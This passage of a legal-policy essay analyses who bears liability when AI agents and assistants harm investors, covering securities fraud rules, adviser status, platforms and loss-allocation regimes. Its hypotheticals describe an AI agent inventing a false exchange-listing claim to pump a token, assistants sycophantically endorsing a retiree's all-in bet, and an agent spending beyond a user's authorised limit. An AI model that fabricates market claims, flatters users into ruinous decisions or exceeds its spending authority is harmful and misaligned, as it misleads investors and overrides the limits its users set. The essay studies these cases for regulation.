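Liability is harder to assign when the operator never saw the false statement. Suppose Maria owns $20,000 of a little-known token and tells an AI agent only to "raise interest in this token". The agent makes up a claim that a major exchange will list the token on Friday and posts it from her account. The price doubles, and Maria sells before anyone discovers that the claim is false.

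If Maria neither wanted a false claim nor knew about this one, she did not intend to deceive anyone. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so the agent has no intent or knowledge of its own that a court could attribute to her. Her position changes if she reads the post, realises that the listing is fictional and sells anyway, because she would then be knowingly profiting from a false claim still posted on her account.

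Whether Maria was reckless depends on how obvious the danger was to her. If the agent had invented a partnership the week before, or if she had switched off a setting that asked her to approve posts, a court could easily find her reckless. She would have a much better defence if she had told the agent to use only published facts and it had always done so before. Most real cases will probably fall between these two, because people know that language models sometimes make things up but not how often a particular agent does.

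A negligence test compares a person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. Anyone who stands to make thousands of dollars from an agent's posts could be expected to read them, or at least to forbid the agent from announcing unsourced news, but Maria did neither.

The table assumes that the token counts as a security or other financial instrument under each law.

| Rule | Required state of mind | Result if Maria never read the post |
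|---|---|---|
| US Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness | Liable only if the danger was obvious |
| US section 17(a), negligence offences | Negligence | Probably liable to the SEC |
| EU Market Abuse Regulation, article 12 | Knew or ought to have known | Probably liable |
| Chinese ban on false market information | Regulators have inferred fault from unchecked publication | Probably liable |

If the token is a memecoin that US law doesn't treat as a security, neither American rule in the table applies. The CFTC has an anti-fraud rule for commodities, but it also requires intent or recklessness. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices without proving intent, although the Supreme Court limited the agency's power to recover victims' money in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). In the EU, the Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation applies the "ought to have known"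 test to crypto-assets on trading platforms.

### Should carelessness be enough?

The main argument for a lower standard is that when liability requires knowledge or something close to it, Maria may be safer if she never reads what her agent writes. She keeps the profit from a false post and can truthfully say she knew nothing about it. Under a negligence standard, she would gain nothing by not reading the posts. It is also far easier for her to prevent the harm by reading a few posts than for thousands of buyers to investigate a supposed listing.

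Another reason is that a five-word instruction to an AI agent is very little evidence of what its author was thinking. Left's jury, by contrast, could read his private messages to a portfolio manager about making "fast money".

People often repeat mistaken claims about investments in good faith, so a broad negligence rule could deter honest investors and small companies from public discussion. Courts would also have to decide how much checking to require of casual posters. The rule would do little against the operators of fake platforms such as Morocoin, whose intent would be easy to prove if authorities could find them and bring them to court.

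Much of this objection concerns the penalty. Legislators could let regulators take back profits and impose civil fines for negligence, and still require a guilty state of mind for prison. US law already works roughly this way for people who sell securities, but not for tokens that aren't securities or hired operators who sell nothing themselves. Legislators could close most of the gap that Maria's case exposes by extending the negligence rule to people who automate promotions of those tokens or run such campaigns for pay. This wouldn't change the law for everyone who talks about stocks.

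### The AI developer

Investors who can't recover their money from a promoter may try to sue the company that built the model. Under *Janus*, the developer doesn't "make" a statement that a customer decides to post. The SEC can sue anyone who knowingly or recklessly gives substantial assistance to a securities violation, but the Supreme Court held in *Central Bank of Denver* (1994) that private investors can't.

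A company that sells a general-purpose model to millions of customers won't normally know about Maria's post. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), an anti-terrorism case, the Supreme Court held that a platform did not aid and abet an attack merely by offering its usual services to everyone, including terrorists. A company that markets software for running crowds of fake investors would have a much weaker defense, as would a developer that learns a customer is running a pump and then helps.

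Developers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. A user who types the false listing claim and asks a model to polish it has provided the information, but if the model invents the claim, the developer looks more like a co-author. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during oral argument in *Gonzalez v. Google* (2023) that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection. The developer's defence is therefore weakest in a case like Maria's, where the operator's intent is also hardest to prove.

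Even without that defence, the developer would be liable only if investors had a valid legal claim, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, doesn't cover such losses either.

The EU's AI Act applies to AI developers and to businesses that use their systems. Article 5, in force since February 2025, prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators do not have to show that a company intended to distort anyone's decisions.

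The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. The average loss in the German pump-and-dump study was €770, which may not count as significant harm, whereas the average Morocoin victim clearly suffered it. Akbulut and colleagues point out that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. Article 5 also covers harm to groups, which gives regulators some basis for combining many small losses.

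Most of Article 50's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Chatbots must tell people they are talking to an AI unless that is obvious, and people who publish deepfakes must disclose them. Providers must also mark synthetic content in a machine-readable format. Those whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to start doing so, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Breaches carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act Update*.

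These duties cover chatbots in investment clubs more fully than AI-written forum posts. Users would have to be told if a WhatsApp "professor" was a language model. AI-written text needs a visible disclosure only if its purpose is to inform the public about matters of public interest, and it is exempt if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A promoter who reads an AI-written stock promotion before posting it may therefore not have to label it as AI-written.

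### The platform

In the US, Section 230 strongly protects platforms against civil claims over users' posts, whether a person or a model wrote them, but it doesn't block federal criminal prosecutions. In the EU, platforms can lose their exemption from liability for users' content if they know it is illegal and fail to act quickly.

Advertising is more contested because platforms help to produce and target it. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest sued Meta over cryptocurrency scam advertisements that used his likeness. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed the case to continue because it was unclear whether Meta's advertising tools had merely displayed the scammers' content or contributed to it. A platform whose AI writes or improves an advertiser's text will find it harder to argue that all the content came from someone else.

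Some governments want platforms to check financial advertisers before taking their money. In November 2025 EU negotiators provisionally agreed on payment rules that would require very large platforms and search engines to verify that these advertisers are authorised. Platforms that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it would also have to reimburse payment companies that had refunded the victims. Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 includes a duty for the largest services to guard against fraudulent advertisements, but the regulator, Ofcom, left that duty to a later phase of its work. The United States had no general equivalent when the EU reached its agreement.

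A duty to verify advertisers would target the paid advertisements where many investment-club scams begin. Someone posing as the president of Citadel Securities couldn't show that the firm had approved the advertisement. But the duty wouldn't cover unpaid posts or conversations that have moved to WhatsApp. Fraudsters could also rent or hijack the account of a verified advertiser, so platforms would need to keep checking who controls an account after they approve it.

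## When is an AI assistant an investment adviser, and which duties fit it?

An AI assistant can cost a customer money without promoting anything, for example by giving an answer that describes a reckless plan as sensible. Nobody has touted a stock or manipulated a price in that case, so the rules against fraudulent promotion are little help. In the United States, the customer's legal position then depends heavily on whether the company behind the assistant is an investment adviser. Advisers owe clients a fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's best interest, while a company that only sells software usually owes its customers much less.

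### Pay, business and advice on securities

The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers any person who, for compensation, either is in the business of advising others on the value of securities or on whether to buy or sell them, or regularly issues reports on securities. The test applies to the company that offers the assistant rather than to the language model, because only the company is a legal person.

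SEC staff explained the test in 1987 in the SEC's *Applicability of the Investment Advisers Act to Financial Planners, Pension Consultants*. It has three elements:

- **Advice on securities.** Recommending a particular share counts, and so does advising someone to buy securities rather than, say, property.
- **Business.** Advice need not be the company's main business. It is enough that the company presents itself as an adviser, charges an identifiable amount for advice, or gives "specific investment advice" on more than rare, isolated occasions. Specific advice includes recommending a category such as medical technology stocks, but not a general suggestion to spread money across securities, life insurance and tangible assets.
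- **Pay.** Any economic benefit counts, including a single fee for a bundle of services, and it can come from someone other than the client.

*Observations on Judicial Approaches to Discerning Investment Adviser Status* (2015) describes a court that took a similarly broad view of pay. The defendants had charged no separate fee for advice, but the court treated their sales commissions and their mixing of clients' money with their own as compensation.

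The table applies the test to four hypothetical products.

| Product | Advice on securities | In the business | Paid | Likely status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chatbot, $20 a month | Yes, if it recommends a stock or type of fund | Disputed | Yes, through the subscription | Unsettled |
| Broker's chatbot, no extra charge | Yes, if it recommends trades | Yes | Yes, through trading revenue | Broker, if the advice is incidental to brokerage |
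| Stock-picking bot, $30 a month, tailored to each user | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adviser |
| Stock-picking bot, $30 a month, same weekly list for everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably an exempt publisher |

A broker is excluded from the definition of investment adviser only if its advice is "solely incidental" to its brokerage business and it receives no special compensation for that advice. A broker that charged $10 a month for its chatbot's recommendations would have trouble meeting the second condition.

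General chatbots are hard to classify. A developer can argue that it sells a general-purpose tool, that users choose the subject, and that it has never called itself an adviser, but the staff's test doesn't require a company to call itself one. A chatbot that recommends funds to thousands of people a day also gives specific advice far more than occasionally. Read literally, the test would classify many companies that sell general assistants as advisers. But staff interpretations don't bind the courts, and a judge could reasonably doubt that a law written for a small profession covers them.

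The SEC has not settled when an AI assistant is an investment adviser. In February 2026, Brian Daly, the director of its Division of Investment Management, asked the industry whether an AI agent's output is marketing material or investment advice, and whether an AI system might have to register, according to Proskauer's *SEC Division of Investment Management Director Brian Daly Signals Innovation-Forward Agenda*.

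### The publisher exclusion and the telephone hotline

Financial newspapers also recommend securities for money, so the Advisers Act excludes the publisher of any "bona fide" newspaper, news magazine or financial publication of general and regular circulation. The U.S. Supreme Court defined the scope of this exclusion in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory company after his criminal convictions, and it sued when he kept publishing investment newsletters.

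The Court ruled for Lowe, concluding that Congress had mainly wanted to regulate personalised advice and had been careful not to license the press. Lowe's newsletters recommended particular securities, but every subscriber got the same recommendations, whatever they owned. The newsletters were bona fide because they contained disinterested commentary rather than a tout's promotions, and regular because Lowe did not time them to market events. His convictions made no difference because the exclusion depends on the publication, whatever the publisher's character.

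A chatbot writes each reply for one person, often someone who has just described their savings, age and fears, even though anyone can subscribe to it as they would to a newsletter. Lowe had not contested a lower court's ruling that he couldn't run a telephone hotline for subscribers who wanted personal advice, and an assistant that knows a user's holdings looks much more like the hotline than the newsletter. People are also likely to ask it about a stock when the price is moving, which makes it hard to claim that its circulation is "regular". If a fund company pays for recommendations, the commentary isn't disinterested either.

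The Court also reasoned that publications sold on the open market do not carry the same dangers of fraud and overreaching as personal communications. Rivals and journalists can read and criticise a bad newsletter, but usually only the user and the company can read a chat with an AI assistant.

Much of what a chatbot writes about investing is impersonal. A question about Nvidia's revenue last quarter should get the same answer whoever asks. The conversation becomes personalised when the user says she is 58 and asks whether to sell. The same product can therefore move from publishing to advising within one conversation, so a rule that classifies whole products as one or the other will misclassify many conversations.

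The Constitution limits how far Congress could go in licensing chatbots. Three justices in *Lowe* thought the Act did cover Lowe's newsletters, but that stopping him from publishing them would violate the First Amendment. Justice Byron White, writing for them, distinguished publishing from the work of a professional who personally takes charge of a client's affairs. Licensing tailored advice is therefore easier to defend than licensing general commentary.

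### What care and loyalty would require of an assistant

An adviser's duty of care includes finding out enough about a client's goals, income and debts to recommend only what is in the client's interest. It can also include monitoring in an ongoing relationship. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers from putting their own interests first and requires them to disclose conflicts fully enough for the client to give informed consent. Advisers owe these duties even if they have failed to register, and the Act voids contract terms that waive compliance with it.

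An adviser that endorsed whatever a client proposed would breach the duty of care even if it earned nothing from the endorsement. To meet the duty, a company would have to make its assistant ask about emergency savings before praising a risky purchase. It would also have to test whether the assistant's assessment changes with the user's opinion. Conlon and Schwardmann found sycophancy in every model they tested, so a company would struggle to argue that it couldn't have foreseen the problem.

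The duty of loyalty matters more for a sponsored assistant. If a fund pays for recommendations, the company would have to disclose the payment, and it could still recommend the fund only to customers for whom the fund is suitable. A "Sponsored" label alone would not be enough, and in the e-book experiment such a label had no clear effect on what people chose.

Some conflicts of interest are less obvious. Fortune points out that ChatGPT recommends companies such as Microsoft, and that users may not realise Microsoft has invested more than $13 billion in ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. Microsoft's size is enough to explain the recommendation, and there is no sign that the investment influenced it. Even so, a human adviser whose firm had the same connection would probably have to disclose it.

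Brokers have had a separate rule, Regulation Best Interest, since June 2020. A broker must act in a retail customer's best interest when it recommends a security or an investment strategy, and must not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. It must disclose conflicts, take reasonable care and have policies to limit the incentives that conflicts create. Unlike an adviser, it generally has no duty to monitor the investment afterwards, and the rule doesn't apply if the customer chooses a stock without a recommendation.

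It is unclear whether that rule covers sycophancy. "Your portfolio is 70% technology shares" is information, while "move a third of it into bonds" is a recommendation. But if a customer proposes putting all her savings into one stock and the chatbot calls it a great plan, the broker could argue that the idea was hers. Accepting that argument would benefit brokers whose chatbots agree with everyone. Regulators could instead treat a tailored endorsement as a recommendation, since both encourage the customer to go ahead.

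### What companies offered investors in 2026

On 15 May 2026 OpenAI began letting some American subscribers connect their bank and investment accounts to ChatGPT, and in June it extended this to its cheaper Plus plan. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month already used ChatGPT for financial matters, including budgeting and questions about their investments. Connected users can ask about their balances, debts and holdings, and the assistant can save their goals as "financial memories", but it can't move money. The AI search company Perplexity had introduced a similar account link the day before OpenAI's launch, according to MobileMasr's *ChatGPT Finance*.

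With that information, an assistant could warn a user that she has credit card debt and no emergency savings, which a newsletter could not do. The information also makes the assistant's replies more personal, and so more like an adviser's. But Zhao and colleagues found that information about users' preferences made models less accurate on financial questions.

OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT is "not a replacement for professional financial advice". It worked with more than 50 finance professionals on a benchmark of difficult personal finance tasks. The default model scored 79 out of 100, but that score combines quality and accuracy, so it doesn't show how often the model would endorse a ruinous plan.

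OpenAI's terms also put some of the responsibility on others. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid customers to build or offer tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. The previous version barred the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" more generally. Brenda Leong, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, interpreted that earlier wording as an attempt to shift responsibility to users. The new wording applies more clearly to businesses that build on OpenAI's models, but neither version establishes whether OpenAI itself is an adviser.

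The cryptocurrency company Coinbase took the opposite approach and registered an AI adviser with the SEC. Coinbase advertises it as an "SEC-registered advisor you can trust", but warns in the small print that its outputs may be inaccurate and can't replace the user's own judgement. Coinbase Advisors' *Form CRS* (2026), a summary that advisers must give retail clients, acknowledges a duty to act in the client's best interest. The company charges no advisory fee but may share the revenue that affiliated companies earn when clients trade or store assets with them. It discloses that this gives it an incentive to steer clients towards those companies.

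Registration has therefore produced a clear duty and clear disclosure of the conflict, but the conflict remains. The advice covers only digital assets, equities and derivatives, though the best recommendation for someone with high-interest debts might be to buy none of these. Coinbase Advisors doesn't monitor accounts, but it periodically reviews the language model's outputs to check that the recommendations match the programme's objectives.

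Other products let an AI trade. The Defiant reports that Coinbase for Agents, launched on 11 June, lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade from a separate sub-account within limits the user sets. OpenAI's terms prohibit automating high-stakes financial actions without human review, but it isn't obvious whether setting a limit in advance counts as reviewing each trade.

Some stockbrokers also let customers connect outside AI agents. Seven Democratic members of Congress, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), wrote to the SEC in June that brokers deny in their disclosures that they supervise, recommend or audit these agents. If the broker makes no recommendation and the developer isn't an adviser, the customer may lose the protection of both sets of duties. Foster and Sherman asked when an agent's developer would have to register and whether a customer's use of an agent reduces the broker's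 obligations.

### The rule the SEC proposed and withdrew

In July 2023, before these products existed, the SEC under then chair Gary Gensler proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in predictive data analytics, meaning software that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to check whether such software put the firm's interests ahead of investors' when interacting with investors and, if it did, to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect.

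Suppose a trading app's software learns that a certain notification makes customers trade more, which earns the firm more money. Under the proposed rule, the firm would have had to change the software so that it no longer favoured the firm over the customer. Disclosing the conflict in the app would not have been enough.

Firms would also have needed written policies and records. According to Cohen Milstein's *Two Administrations, Two Divergent Approaches in Regulating Investment Advisors' AI Use*, opponents said the rule would be expensive to follow and would discourage innovation. They also said its definition of "covered technology" was broad enough to include an Excel spreadsheet. The SEC, under Paul Atkins, withdrew the proposal and 13 others in June 2025.

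The complaint about spreadsheets justified narrowing the definition, but not abandoning the idea that some conflicts need more than disclosure. But the rule would have missed much of the problem with AI assistants. It applied only to brokers and advisers, so the developer of a general chatbot would not have been covered unless the SEC decided it was an adviser. The rule was also limited to conflicts of interest, so it would not have covered a bullish bias that earned the firm nothing. It might have covered sycophancy if a firm used it to keep customers trading.

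The SEC's recent statements favour flexibility. In his May 2026 speech, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, Atkins cited the SEC's accommodation of electronic trading in the late 1990s as a good example of it. Daly said in February that worries about liability were slowing the use of AI in investment management but "should not be insurmountable", according to Orrick's *SEC official envisions AI modernizing adviser-investor communications* (2026). In a January speech about how advisers vote clients' shares, he said that models able to carry out their own recommendations shouldn't replace human judgement, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Official Says Investment Advisors Can Use AI for Proxy Votes* (2026).

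By October, the division was telling advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026). Many advisers may not be ready. Shaw (2026) reports in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks* that few firms have adopted clear policies on human oversight.

### Europe, Britain and Canada

Under MiFID II, the EU's main investment law, a firm gives investment advice when it makes a personal recommendation to a client about a transaction in a financial instrument. A recommendation is personal if the firm presents it as suitable for that client or bases it on their circumstances. Recommendations issued only to the general public don't count. A firm that gives advice must assess whether the investment suits the client's knowledge, finances and tolerance for risk. Unlike US law, the definition doesn't separately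 require that the adviser be paid, although MiFID II applies to firms that provide investment services as a regular business.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) said in May 2024 that a firm's management remains responsible for the firm's decisions, whether people or AI tools make them. That helps customers of authorised firms but does much less for someone who consults a general chatbot, whose developer has no authorisation and may deny offering an investment service.

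Britain has the same gap because the FCA considers general-purpose chatbots outside its remit. Authorised firms have a "Consumer Duty" to aim for good outcomes for retail customers. Since April 2026 they have also been able to offer "targeted support", in which they suggest a course of action designed for people in similar circumstances without giving full personal advice. A bank's chatbot could suggest investing to customers who have kept large cash balances for years. Firms can legally offer cheaper guidance this way, but they still have to define the group sensibly.

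Canada requires human oversight of AI recommendations, which makes it the strictest of the four countries on automation. According to the Ontario Securities Commission, automated advisers have used algorithms to manage Canadians' money since 2014, with people overseeing the decisions, while the United States, Britain and Australia appear to allow similar services with little or no human involvement.

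Human oversight can catch an absurd recommendation, but a person who approves hundreds a day may stop reading them carefully. Oversight also makes each recommendation more expensive, and it doesn't protect a Canadian who asks a general chatbot instead of a regulated firm.

### Five ways to allocate a loss

Suppose Ruth, 58, tells an AI assistant that she wants to put all $40,000 of her savings into one token and explains why she is sure it will rise. The assistant calls the plan bold but well reasoned. She buys the token, it falls 80%, and she loses $32,000. Nobody paid for the endorsement, and the token counts as a security. The table shows, in simplified form, what would happen under five possible rules.

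| Rule | Who bears Ruth's loss | What someone must prove | What the developer is led to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | Ruth, if the disclosures were accurate | A missing or misleading disclosure | Write clear warnings |
| Fiduciary duty | The company, if it breached the duty and Ruth can claim damages | An advisory relationship and a breach; for damages, also that it caused the loss | Ask about her finances and challenge the plan, or refuse to advise |
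| Negligence | The company, if it was careless | A duty, a lack of reasonable care, and a loss that resulted | Fix foreseeable faults when the fix is worth its cost |
| Strict liability | The company | Defective advice and a loss that resulted, but no fault | Prevent errors, charge more, or withdraw |
| Registration, testing and records | Ruth, unless another rule compensates her | Failure to register, test or keep records | Test before release and keep evidence |

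**Disclosure only.** A company could meet this rule by telling Ruth that she was talking to an AI that makes mistakes. The main objection is that this message gives the company no reason to make its assistant less agreeable, and experiments offer little evidence that labels protect people. Supporters can answer that disclosure costs companies little and keeps advice available to everyone. Specific disclosures would be more useful. Ruth would learn much more from "In our tests, this assistant endorsed one in eight plans to put all of someone's savings into a single asset" than from "AI can make mistakes".

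**Fiduciary duty.** An adviser would have had to find out that the $40,000 was all Ruth had, and then advise her against the plan. If she had bought the token anyway after a clear warning, the adviser would not have breached the duty. Even if the adviser had breached it, Ruth might not have gotten her money back. In *Transamerica Mortgage Advisors v. Lewis* (1979), the Supreme Court held that clients can't sue for damages under the Advisers Act, though they can ask a court to cancel the contract and return their fees. For anything more, Ruth would depend on the SEC or state law.

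The duty could begin only when an assistant makes a recommendation based on someone's circumstances. Critics object that no company can know millions of casual users the way an adviser knows clients, so developers would block questions about investing, but this limit would leave casual questions outside the duty. Coinbase has accepted the duty for a service with no advisory fee, so the duty does not rule out free advice. But trading revenue may help pay for that service, and a company without such revenue might have to charge.

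**Negligence.** Courts sometimes judge care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand proposed in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose 50,000 users a year ask about plans like Ruth's, and a less sycophantic assistant would persuade one in 50 of them to avoid an average loss of $10,000. The improvement would prevent $10 million of losses, so a company that refused to spend $2 million on it would be negligent. If it would change only one mind in 1,000, it would prevent just $500,000 of losses, and the company could reasonably decline.

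Ruth would have the most difficulty proving causation, because she wanted the token before she asked the assistant about it. If she would have bought it whatever the assistant replied, the endorsement caused none of her loss. If good advice would have persuaded her to invest only $2,000, she would still have lost $1,600, so the bad advice cost her $30,400. American courts are also reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses.

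Critics of a negligence rule also say that developers can't tell in advance how much testing a jury will consider reasonable. Regulators could reduce that uncertainty by publishing standard tests. A company that passed them would have good evidence of care, though it should not be immune if it ignored users' complaints afterwards.

**Strict liability** spares Ruth from investigating how the company trained its model. The objection is that investments can fail even after good advice, so a company that covered every loss would be giving its users free insurance. If Ruth's token had been equally likely to double or fall by 80%, she could have expected to gain $4,000 on average. Full compensation for losses would have raised her expected gain to $20,000, giving her a stronger incentive to gamble, and the company would have expected to pay $16,000.

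The usual reply is to compensate people only for losses caused by defective advice. Endorsing the plan without asking about Ruth's other savings could count as a defect, while a fall in the price of a sensible index fund would not. But deciding what counts as defective involves much of the same argument about reasonable care that strict liability was meant to avoid.

Strict liability is also the rule most likely to remove useful advice. Suppose an assistant leaves 95 of 100 users better off by $300 each and causes the other five to lose $3,000 each. The users gain $13,500 overall. If the company earns $100 from each user but must pay $15,000 in compensation, it loses $5,000 before any other costs and will probably withdraw the service. It could stay in business by charging at least $150, which is less than the average benefit of $285 after compensation, but the people who most need cheap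 advice might not pay.

A regulator could require a company to test its assistant on hundreds of invented customers like Ruth before each major update. Testers would give an enthusiastic customer and a doubtful one the same finances, then check whether the advice changed. The company would also have to save the conversation, the model version and its instructions whenever the assistant made a personal recommendation. Foster and Sherman note that AI outputs can be hard to reproduce, so without these records Ruth might not be able to prove what advice she received.

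Testing can't rule out rare failures. If an assistant endorsed none of 300 reckless plans, its true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. At that rate, it would make about 1,000 bad endorsements in 100,000 similar conversations. Registration therefore works better combined with liability than as a replacement for it.

The main objection is that licences and record-keeping favour large companies, and that storing intimate financial conversations endangers privacy. Advisers already complain about record-keeping. In May 2026 two industry associations urged the SEC to modernise its record-keeping rules, partly because AI generates so much more data, according to Law360's *AI Heightens Old Compliance Risks for Investment Advisers* (2026). A regulator could reduce the burden by exempting small services and general questions and setting a deadline for deleting records, but a company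 would still need to detect when a general conversation had become personal.

### The state lawsuits against OpenAI

Courts may soon clarify how far a developer is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida sued in June, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections".

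None of this concerns investments, but the same fault could lead a model to agree with both a delusion and a ruinous financial plan. If the states win because OpenAI misdescribed its product, investors could make a similar argument against a company that advertised trustworthy advice while knowing that its assistant endorsed almost anything. A ruling based on physical danger would help investors much less, since they lost only money. A settlement might change how ChatGPT behaves without deciding any of these questions.

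### Matching the duty to the product

The case for a duty grows as the assistant has more information about the user and does more for them. Someone who asks a general chatbot what a bond is needs an accurate answer, and a fiduciary relationship would add little except cost. Ruth, however, described her savings and got a verdict on her plan. At that point the company should owe her care and loyalty, whether or not it calls the product an adviser, and she should be able to recover the losses its carelessness caused. Testing and records would make such a claim provable and let a careful company defend itself.

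Strict liability fits well in the narrower case where an agent spends more than the user authorised. If the user authorises $500 and the agent spends $5,000, the error can be seen in the trading log, and nobody has to judge whether the advice was good. The agent's provider is also better placed than the user to build a spending limit that works. Making the provider pay for losses on the unauthorised $4,500 would not make it an insurer of ordinary investment risk.
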